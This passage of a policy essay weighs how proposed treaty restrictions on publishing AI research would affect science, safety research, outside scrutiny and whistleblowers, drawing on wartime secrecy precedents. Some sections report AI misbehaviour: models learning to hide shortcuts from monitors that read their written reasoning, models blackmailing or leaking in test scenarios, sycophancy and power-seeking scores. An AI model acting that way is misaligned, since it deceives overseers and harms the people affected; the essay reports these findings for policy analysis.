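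Among the strongest models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. A rival who stole a leader's methods would therefore still be far behind without the leader's chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms eventually add nothing until training runs are large enough to use them. A leak would then do limited damage at the frontier under a treaty that located the large clusters.

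Methods matter much more below the frontier. Over the period, the compute major developers needed for a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would put everyone below the frontier, where a leaked or rediscovered method could help a great deal.

Slower diffusion wouldn't keep a capability scarce forever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models small developers catching up with large ones as AI gets cheaper. In that model, if large developers kept more of their innovations to themselves, small developers' progress could slow substantially, but they would still catch up in the long run unless large developers shared no progress at all.

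### When AI systems do the research

Counting researchers stops being useful once AI systems do most of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A hidden project would then need only chips and a sufficiently capable model. It would have no staff to interview and few people who might inform on it. This would worsen what Scher calls the hardest problem in verification, secret data centres.

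Monitoring a machine raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, and adding AI research to the forbidden topics would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered every relevant chip would be much harder, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Governments could also require chips to run only approved models, but the closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record.

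The alternative is to stop such models from existing or spreading. Scher suggests that a treaty might limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. He concedes that no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

The ban on releasing weights and the ban on research depend on each other. If a company released the weights of a model able to do AI research, others could use the model to do that research, and inspectors could not interview it as they could human researchers. AISI points out that such a release is permanent. The longer governments waited to restrict releases, the more capable the models already in circulation would be, and a later treaty could not recall them.

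## What does secrecy cost science?

A halt agreement would deliberately slow research on training large models, so lost progress there would mean the agreement was working. The harm that counts against it would be to other work, such as that of a biologist who borrows training methods from language models, or a permitted project that looks too much like a forbidden one. Nobody has measured this harm for AI, because no government has tried a ban. But economists have measured what happened when wars or patents cut inventors and scientists off from each other's work.

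### Lost follow-on work

Between July 1940 and the end of the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, roughly one in every 25 filed, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that end date as a natural experiment, since an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and looked at how the difference between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

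Inventions kept secret for longer led to less later work, at least when the inventors had no government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1945, which stayed secret for less time than those from 1940, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent. Gross also estimates that they received about 1.65 times as many citations. Applications that officials reviewed but did not make secret showed no such pattern, so secrecy seems to be the cause. Contractors' patents showed no loss, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to disclose inventions to military suppliers.

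The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross thinks secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but the ideas survived. Secrecy affected some companies' own patenting for much longer. Among firms that had patents before the war and received at least one secrecy order, those with a larger share of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

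He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. Judging by word use, the policy achieved its aim, since terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and in other patents only in 1945, when the orders ended.

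AI companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents, so the damage to patent rights matters less for them than the loss of disclosure. The recovery after 1945 is only modestly reassuring, because nearly all the wartime orders lasted five years at most, while MIRI's drafters envision restrictions lasting decades.

The First World War cut scientists off from much of the best work in their fields. Journals from the other side arrived late, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the new work and weren't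 merely refusing to cite it.

The three economists then compared fields that had relied on top research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the output of American biochemists fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the other half. The results held when the economists allowed for wartime disruption specific to each camp and field, and when they left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work.

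The 30% figure probably overstates what a ban on AI methods would do to a protein laboratory. The biochemists lost new research on their own subject, whereas the laboratory would lose new training methods, which are only one of the things it needs, and could still use everything published before the ban. But the finding about the top 1% suggests that even a narrow ban could do significant harm. MIRI's November 2025 report proposes restricting only the most significant improvements, and those are the papers that other fields would miss most.

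### Newcomers

Easier access to research tools seems to bring in new people. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with the patent holder, Du Pont, that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper and simpler for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on those mice with research that built on engineered mice outside the agreements, before and after the agreements took effect. Follow-on research increased significantly, mostly because scientists took it in more varied directions. The journal version also reports that new researchers entered the field and that scientists did not create fewer new mice.

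The papers describing the mice were already public, and the agreements made a finished tool easier to use, much as releasing a model's weights does. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of banning weight releases than about the effects of banning the publication of methods. It suggests that a ban on releasing weights would harm science mainly by reducing the variety of research, because fewer outsiders would try unusual things with the models.

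A ban on publishing would probably also hit newcomers hardest, since they have no unpublished results of their own to fall back on.

### Repeated work and uncorrected mistakes

Secrecy also makes people repeat work. Academics, for example, spent years reinventing the public-key cryptography that GCHQ already had. In AI, the most wasteful repetition would be of large failed experiments, because a laboratory that can't read about another's failure may pay to repeat it.

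Publication also lets other researchers correct mistakes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), scientists widely believe they need open exchange to vet each other's ideas and to check results by repeating them. In 2022, for example, DeepMind corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had published two years earlier for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training text.

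MIRI's drafters would be glad if nobody had found that correction. Wasted effort and uncorrected mistakes would help a halt as long as they were confined to frontier training. They would do harm if the restrictions also covered a method that hospitals used to read scans, because outside statisticians couldn't check it.

### Too much secrecy

Officials who control information have reasons to restrict too much of it. They will be blamed if a published paper causes harm, but few people will notice a discovery that didn't happen. In the wartime patent programme, staff from four agencies reviewed applications, and any one of them could trigger a secrecy order by recommending it. To lift an order early, the other three had to agree, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in force.

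The reviewers seem to have picked important inventions at the start, since secret patents went on to receive more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Too much stayed secret because they were slow to lift the secrecy. MIRI's later draft has a similar weakness, because an American or Chinese veto could keep a ban in place. The White House promises in its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) to roll back classification that needlessly keeps experts from contributing, but it gives no figure for how much there is.

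Expert reviewers can also disagree about a paper or change their minds. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu: the ferret study by Ron Fouchier for which the Dutch government demanded an export licence, and a similar study by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. In December the board recommended that the journals leave out experimental details. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it feared a bioterror attack and worried that more laboratories would take up the work, making an accidental release more likely.

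Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* recounts that *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to leave out details if the government would develop a mechanism for handling them. When the board met again at the end of March 2012, it had revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing, but there was still no workable way to give sensitive results only to people who needed them. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after revision.

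According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance teams could use them soon. The NIH endorsed publication in April, while the Dutch government was still holding up Fouchier's paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

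The episode delayed two papers by about half a year, which is a small loss. The split vote matters more for AI. Eighteen well-informed people with secret briefings divided two to one over what a finished manuscript would let a reader do. The Research Controls division in MIRI's drafts would have a harder task, since it would often have to judge methods tested only on small models. The board concluded that reviewers should look for possible misuse early in the research, well before there is a manuscript.

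The board's general rule could also support MIRI's position. The board favours unrestricted publication except in two cases. The first is information that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm soon, which papers on cheaper training would rarely contain. The second is a risk so large that no benefit could justify it, and MIRI thinks superintelligence poses such a risk.

### The directive of 1985

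American policy has tried to keep universities out of such disputes by allowing only one kind of restriction, classification. In September 1985 President Reagan signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", a category that the export rules also exempt. Under the directive, the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and agencies should use classification where national security requires control. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money and must review its grants periodically.

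The Soviet Union was then acquiring a good deal of American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences panel had found in 1982 that universities and open publication contributed little to the loss. The directive left researchers with a fairly clear choice between open and classified work, and discouraged officials from inventing vaguer categories in between. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon warned of a loophole. The directive allows restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can add more.

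The directive is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008 and 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2010). The Congressional Research Service says the framework "has largely persisted" and notes that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged its principles still valid in 2024. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the directive "still-current" but says its premise, that openness is an advantage, is under pressure.

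Most of the recent rules restrict whom scientists work with, not their results. The National Science Foundation limits awards to people and institutions tied to certain foreign talent programmes. The White House wants to stop money for fundamental research from reaching listed Chinese military companies. In December 2026 research organisations were still objecting to a softened set of limits on international partnerships, saying the limits could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

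NSDD-189, a 1985 directive that covers only federally funded research, would do little to stop an AI research ban. Private companies pay for most frontier training, and a law carrying out a halt agreement would fall under the directive's exception for statutes. But the directive shows what universities would lose. MIRI's "controlled" research, which scientists could do and publish under monitoring, is the kind of middle category that the directive tried to avoid. Research also loses its exemption from the export rules once the researchers accept national-security restrictions on it, so a university that agreed to let officials hold back AI papers might need licences to discuss the work with foreign students.

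### What would stop, and who would notice

The two MIRI drafts would affect very different amounts of machine learning. The table gives a rough estimate based on the wording of their research articles.

| Kind of research | Book draft | November 2025 report | Fields that would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures and training algorithms | Restricted | Restricted if the gain is large | Protein, DNA and weather modelling |
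| Learning from few examples | Restricted if it improves frontier methods | Restricted if it significantly advances general abilities | Medical imaging, rare diseases |
| Training across separate sites | Restricted | Probably allowed if it can't evade the compute limits | Hospitals that can't pool patient records |
| Faster AI chips | Restricted | Restricted | Climate and physics simulation |
| Applying existing methods to one task | Mostly allowed | Allowed | Very few |

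The report's version would mainly affect frontier companies and the academics closest to them, probably several thousand people. The book draft's version would probably affect a large share of the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, because those conferences routinely publish papers on slightly better training algorithms or data filters.

Science outside AI depends on this work because methods developed in one field can be used in another. Google researchers designed the transformer for translation, and DeepMind later adapted its attention mechanism for the protein model AlphaFold. The report's exemption for specific applications would let scientists keep building models like AlphaFold from known methods, but they would get few new ones because the general-purpose research that produces them would have stopped.

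Methods also move in the other direction. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, uses a new architecture that handles very long sequences with less computation than a transformer. Long sequences matter for text too, so a paper describing the architecture could count as advancing general-purpose systems. The model has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is over twice the cap in both drafts, so its makers would need one of the exceptions the drafts allow.

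The chip restrictions would have the widest effects outside AI. Many of the supercomputers that simulate the climate or nuclear fusion do most of their arithmetic on accelerators closely related to those that train AI. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has more than 37,000 of them. Under the drafts, machines like it would have to operate as monitored facilities, and their successors would have no better chips.

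### Is the harm outside AI negligible?

Scher and colleagues say they are "hopeful" that the research limits can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if the limits must be somewhat broad within it. Nobody has written these rules, but the report's exemptions partly support that hope, because they would let applied medical projects continue and let scientists keep using today's general-purpose models. For the next few years, most laboratories outside computer science would probably notice little difference.

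Over the decades that MIRI has in mind, the cost to science does not look "negligible". The chip rules alone would hold back simulation in physics and climate science, and fields that borrow from machine learning would miss out on new advances. The largest loss would be the better general-purpose models that nobody would be allowed to build. The drafters acknowledge this loss, listing "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" first among the drawbacks, along with costs to industry and financial markets.

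They reply that the losses are justified, because racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous, and governments would never accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. Some invented numbers show how strong that argument is. Suppose a halt lasted 20 years, and that better AI would otherwise have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year. The halt would result in 12 million deaths that AI would have prevented, equal to about 0.15% of the people alive today. It would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. If AI would have prevented 10% of all deaths, the threshold would be 1.5 points.

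Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that a halt would remove most of it should therefore accept very large losses to medicine. Counting future generations would strengthen the case. The case would be weaker if the halt collapsed after a few years, since the delay would have harmed patients and might not have made anyone safer.

The calculation also covers the whole halt, including the limits on large training runs. The research limits have to justify the harm they do by the risk they remove beyond what a compute cap would. If algorithms keep improving as they have, a cap alone would not stay effective for long, and adding research limits could bring a large benefit. But that benefit comes mostly from stopping big improvements. Restricting every small gain in efficiency, or every paper on training across hospitals, would add a good deal of harm for much less safety, so the narrower version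 is better even by MIRI's own reasoning.

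## What would limits on publication do to AI safety research and outside scrutiny?

Advocates of a halt want to allow time for research on making AI safe. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers normally build such a record by publishing results and checking each other's. But many of their results are about how to train models, which is what the drafts would restrict.

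Researchers would also have only fairly weak models to study. The drafters expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, when people could not recover from a failure. Some companies hope to have AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team for this, since disbanded, and Anthropic has been pursuing the idea too. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly or may be untrustworthy, and that building stronger ones would add to the danger. If they are right, people will have to do much of the work slowly, on models well short of superintelligence, and will need each other's results.

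### A safety method that made chatbots useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could easily write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each clip a score *r* that predicted people's choices:

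$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The system practised, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that earned high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

In 2022 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3, using people's rankings of written answers. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November, and other companies soon adopted the method. RLHF made models more willing to follow instructions and better at refusing harmful requests. It also turned a subject of research into a product that attracted enormous investment.

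The RLHF stage for the largest of the 2022 models took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. This stage used about half the compute at which the MIRI drafts would require developers to report a run, so neither the compute cap nor the whitelist would have blocked it, and only Article VIII could have. The book draft would clearly have covered RLHF, since it restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that makes models more capable or more efficient to use.

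It is less clear what would have happened under the November 2025 report. People preferred a model with less than a hundredth of the large one's weights, but they were judging how well it followed instructions. The small model knew much less than the large one, so the saving in size is less dramatic than it looks. In 2017, when the only evidence came from simulated robots and video games, a Research Controls division would have had little reason to act.

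Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended the work in 2023. He argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make models useful, and that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable models already were, leading to a more abrupt jump later. Critics think RLHF sped up the commercial race. The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would have developed it. A worldwide research ban would change that calculation because it would stop the others too.

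### Do safety tests measure safety?

Safety and capability also overlap in how researchers measure progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow a model's general ability. The title is the researchers' term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They collected scores for 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and reading. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. This mix captured about 71% of the variation. A model's general ability score is then

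$$s_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j$$

where *B* is model *i*'s standardised score on test *j* and *v* is that test's weight. Finally they compared the models' ranking on general ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are the same, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
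|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | It seeks little power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

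Tests of general ability agreed with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety tests are hard to distinguish from ability tests. Researchers have used QuALITY to study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues argue that scalable oversight methods have tended to become general ways of getting better answers, for example in mathematics.

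These correlations show that stronger models do better on some safety tests, but not that safety research makes models stronger, which is what a treaty body would want to know. Still, when a test follows ability this closely, a training method that raises the score will often improve the model's general ability too, and Article VIII might cover that method. Sycophancy is a more hopeful case. It got worse as models got stronger, so a halt would probably stop it getting worse, and researchers could try to reduce it without making models more capable.

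Later studies also suggest that how a model behaves is largely separate from how capable it is. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety, measured by their tendency to use dangerous tools, and their standing in a popular chatbot ranking.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured models' knowledge with two exam-style tests. Models with higher scores were better at customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60 across 20 models) but did somewhat worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44 across 21 models). When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, though the true value could still be −0.44. Developers' choices seem to matter more. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for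 OpenAI's o3-mini.

This suggests that safety research during a halt would have plenty to improve without stronger models. But anyone trying to copy the safer model would want to know how OpenAI trained it, and a detailed account might also include methods that raise its capabilities.

A treaty could try to use such measurements to define safety research, exempting work on goals that have little to do with general ability. Ren and colleagues recommend defining the field that way for scientific purposes, but it would be a fragile legal test because the correlations can change as more models are tested. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. The trade-off disappeared when they had 18 models, with a correlation of 0.02.

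Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently, so officials would have to choose which test of "bias" or "refusal" counted. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety test scores would track models' general ability. The Research Controls division would often have to make that prediction from a research plan.

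### Who would exempt safety work?

Neither draft of Article VIII exempts safety research. The closest provision is in the later draft's article on training, which lets the international body authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. An exception could allow a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or give smaller monitored runs a presumption of approval.

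Alignment methods usually change a model rather than evaluate it, so a new way of training models to be honest would qualify for an exception only if the Director-General counted it among the other safe activities. The exceptions also cover only training runs, so they would not give anyone a right to publish. Any technique that changes how a model learns would normally have to be on the whitelist before researchers could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP, and the draft has no quicker route for safety techniques.

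Inspectors would also watch alignment researchers more closely than most. Scher counts an organisation as high-risk if its permitted work resembles banned research, as the work of many alignment laboratories would. He lists possible measures for such organisations, including resident auditors, AI review of their code, and official review of research plans and papers.

Under the report's wording, people who test finished models, study their internal workings or build monitors for them could probably publish nearly everything, but those who develop new training methods would often need a ruling first. Under the later draft's staged plan, the world would turn its resources to alignment and other problems once the halt is in place, so the lack of an explicit exemption looks more like an oversight than a policy. Even so, a cautious official could use the general wording to hold back a useful paper.

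### Could a company publish its mistake?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of another AI system, to catch misbehaviour. This check can fail if training penalises what the model writes in its reasoning. For example, if a company accidentally penalises shortcuts that appear in the written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

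Anyone who read only the written reasoning would then think the model was behaving better. OpenAI researchers deliberately produced a similar effect in an experiment published in March 2025. Other developers could make the same mistake without noticing, so they would gain a good deal if the company reported it.

Under the November 2025 report, the company could almost certainly publish the finding, because it would mainly warn developers against something and wouldn't offer a stronger model or save compute. The book draft is less clear, because it restricts any improvement in training methods that raises capabilities, and a developer who followed the warning might get a model that solved more tasks properly. If the division restricted the paper at all, it would probably treat it as controlled research, which authors are allowed to publish.

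A fuller account would be harder to approve for publication. To repeat the test, other researchers would want to know what tasks the model practised on, how the company scored them and how it detected shortcuts the model didn't mention. That information would also help a competitor build a better training programme. The company could leave out the tasks and scoring and still convey the main lesson, but outsiders would have more trouble judging how general the lesson is.

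The report's test also covers research that would "undermine verification". If inspectors relied on reading models' reasoning, someone could use the same finding to train a model to hide forbidden work from them. Restricting the paper for that reason would be a mistake, because inspectors need to know that the reasoning can mislead them, and a developer can mistakenly penalise written reasoning without having read the paper. The division could do better by using the finding itself and refusing to approve training code that penalises written reasoning.

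Under a halt, the company couldn't do a full-scale frontier run, but it could make the same error in permitted further training of an existing model. Neither Article VIII nor the whitelist would require the company to tell the public. The treaty body might learn of the error by monitoring the run, but its test results would be secret by default.

### Checking companies from outside

The benchmark studies are examples of what outsiders can do when companies and test designers disclose enough. All five authors of the study by Wang and colleagues describe themselves as independent researchers. Using published test code and access to the models, they examined R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the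 records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this useless program scores 0.690. It beat five of the 21 real models.

Outsiders have also caught misleading reports from large companies. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on one part of the bias test BBQ as evidence of safety. The test's designers had included that part only for comparison, and its scores closely follow models' general ability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy scores on BBQ resembled scores on reasoning tests more than scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy was often the only measure of bias that companies reported with new models.

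Article VIII would allow all this work, since none of it improves a training method. But the work depends on companies publishing their scores and letting outsiders test their models. Journalists and legislators seldom run such tests and rely on those who do. Companies already limit what evaluators may reveal, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research, and a secrecy law would give them a stronger reason to refuse to publish scores or allow outside tests.

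The official tests the report proposes wouldn't fill the gap. Staff of the treaty body would test new models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. Member governments might learn which tests the staff had run and perhaps receive a summary, but would not get access to another country's models without the owner's permission. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency also has a confidentiality rule and still publishes regular, detailed reports. That is a fair precedent, but the agency can describe a country's uranium stock without explaining how to enrich it, while a convincing report on a model's dangerous abilities may have to explain how the testers brought them out.

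### Staff, evaluators and sensitive findings

Evaluators also learn about models by talking to the people who build them, and a secrecy law would affect those conversations. A company that shares unreleased models with evaluators needs rules about what its staff can tell them, and an employee can break one with good intentions. If the company fired the employee, outsiders would struggle to judge who was right without seeing the messages and the rules.

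A dismissal like that could also make other staff more cautious about telling evaluators what they need to know, whatever the company intended. A born-secret law for training methods would make this worse, because an employee who misjudged what to tell an evaluator could face prosecution as well as dismissal. Many would probably say less than the law allowed.

Some safety findings should be kept secret, at least for a time. A paper that shows exactly how testers got a model to explain how to build a biological weapon helps every reader do the same. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later models may learn to recognise them. AgentHarm, which measures whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, published part of its test set and kept the rest private.

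These cases call for withholding particular details, usually for a limited time, while telling the public that a problem exists. They have little to do with how cheaply someone can train a model. A rule for safety findings would have to be based on whether a reader could use the details to cause harm and who needs them to prevent it, and neither is a criterion in Article VIII.

### What a whistleblower could say, and to whom

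The drafters deal more fully with insiders who report violations. Article X of the report would offer them asylum, cancel secrecy contracts, and forbid dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, lawsuits and prosecution in retaliation for a protected disclosure. It would cover employees, suppliers, contractors, public officials and family members, and let them report anonymously. Revealing a protected informant's identity without permission would violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear non-proliferation system has no comparable protection.

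Article X would protect informants only if they gave the coalition or a member government credible information about violations of the agreement or other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction". It would not protect someone who took a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, or an engineer who told a newspaper that her company had exaggerated a safety result. The engineer would have to rely on national law, which a new secrecy rule might have weakened.

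In another respect the protection is surprisingly broad, because any member government can receive a report. An American engineer could apparently give the Chinese government evidence of a violation, and the US government could not lawfully prosecute her for it. That makes sense in a treaty between rivals, since her own government might be responsible for the violation. But it is hard to imagine either country accepting it. If negotiators allowed reports only to the treaty body, the effect of a report would depend on that body's willingness to act.

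### Who would hold the knowledge?

Critics of a halt worry that it would concentrate power, and secrecy adds to that concern. The report would require the treaty body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, including inspection results, declarations and information about other countries' training runs. Other members would see what the two governments chose to share, and the public would see less. Companies that had stopped publishing would still know their own methods. After ten years, most of the people able to judge whether the restrictions were still needed could be working for the organisations that enforced them.

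The use of force makes this problem more serious. Under the report's proposal, governments could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb a project if credible evidence showed it was aimed at superintelligence. The attacker would have to publish a statement naming its target and explaining its purpose, at the start or as soon as security allowed. Independent experts would then have to judge whether the research was dangerous, though they might never have been allowed to read about research of that kind. A statement about a large hidden data centre would be much easier to check.

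Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse a system that centralises AI hardware, monitors training runs and tracks researchers, but they consider the present course far more dangerous in this respect. A private company, perhaps with some government involvement, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. Control might then rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", who could gain unrivalled economic and military power if the system obeyed them. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give societies time to build institutions that could share the power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that controls shared between countries, narrow powers and transparency could reduce abuse.

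That is a strong answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is near and its makers could control it. Two governments watching each other's data centres are less frightening than a handful of people with an unbeatable technology. The answer is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, since people would then live with the surveillance for a long time and gain less from it.

The answer also defends the agreement as a whole, but the secrecy rules need their own defence. The limits on chips and training runs are the main barrier to a small group racing ahead. A ban on dangerous research would help by preventing such a group from getting ahead through better algorithms. A ban on publishing that research adds some protection, but it weakens transparency, one of the safeguards the drafters rely on against abuse. They could reduce this conflict by requiring the treaty body to publish its reasons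 for each restriction, even when it kept the method secret. Neither version of Article VIII requires this.

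## Are there less drastic ways to limit the spread of dangerous methods?

Governments and scientists could slow the spread of training methods without making the research illegal. Scientists could withhold their own results, or reviewers could delay papers. A country could also keep methods from its rivals while its own laboratories continued to use them. A newer idea would instead have rivals open their research to each other, so that nobody gained a hidden lead.

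### The physicists' silence

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked colleagues to keep such work secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*).

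Fermi agreed to withhold publication after his colleagues outvoted him, and in March Columbia asked the main American physics journal to hold the university's papers on the subject. Szilard's group then proposed a general scheme in which authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed.

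Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to agree to secrecy. Szilard had written to them in February, promising a cable if others agreed, but no cable came for weeks. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. When the proposal finally arrived, it seemed to come from two refugees who couldn't speak for American physics. The French doubted that everyone would comply, wanted the credit to help raise money for nuclear power, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributes the refusal to a single letter printed too early. Weart's explanation is more convincing because he used the French group's papers and interviewed one of its members.

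In April Joliot's group published an estimate that each split releases three or four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly wrote to their governments about it.

A year later, with Europe at war, the Americans tried again. The reactor they had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any, so graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly later in 1940 and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

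Weart thinks publishing the figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Some historians are more doubtful, because other German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army judged pure graphite too expensive. Still, it is the best-known case of a rival getting a withheld result wrong.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, not realizing it was connected to fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists. Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on fission, without any government order.

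By then German troops were overrunning France, and the physicists had a common enemy. There were also few of them, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so authors would still get credit for being first. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication. AI researchers are far more numerous, can post a paper online without an editor, and mostly work for competing companies.

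The physicists' aim also differed from MIRI's. They wanted to keep results from Germany while American work went ahead. The committee's secrecy soon became part of a government weapons programme. According to Quist, the scientists who ran wartime research adopted strict need-to-know rules themselves, partly to convince the army and navy that academics could keep secrets.

### Asilomar

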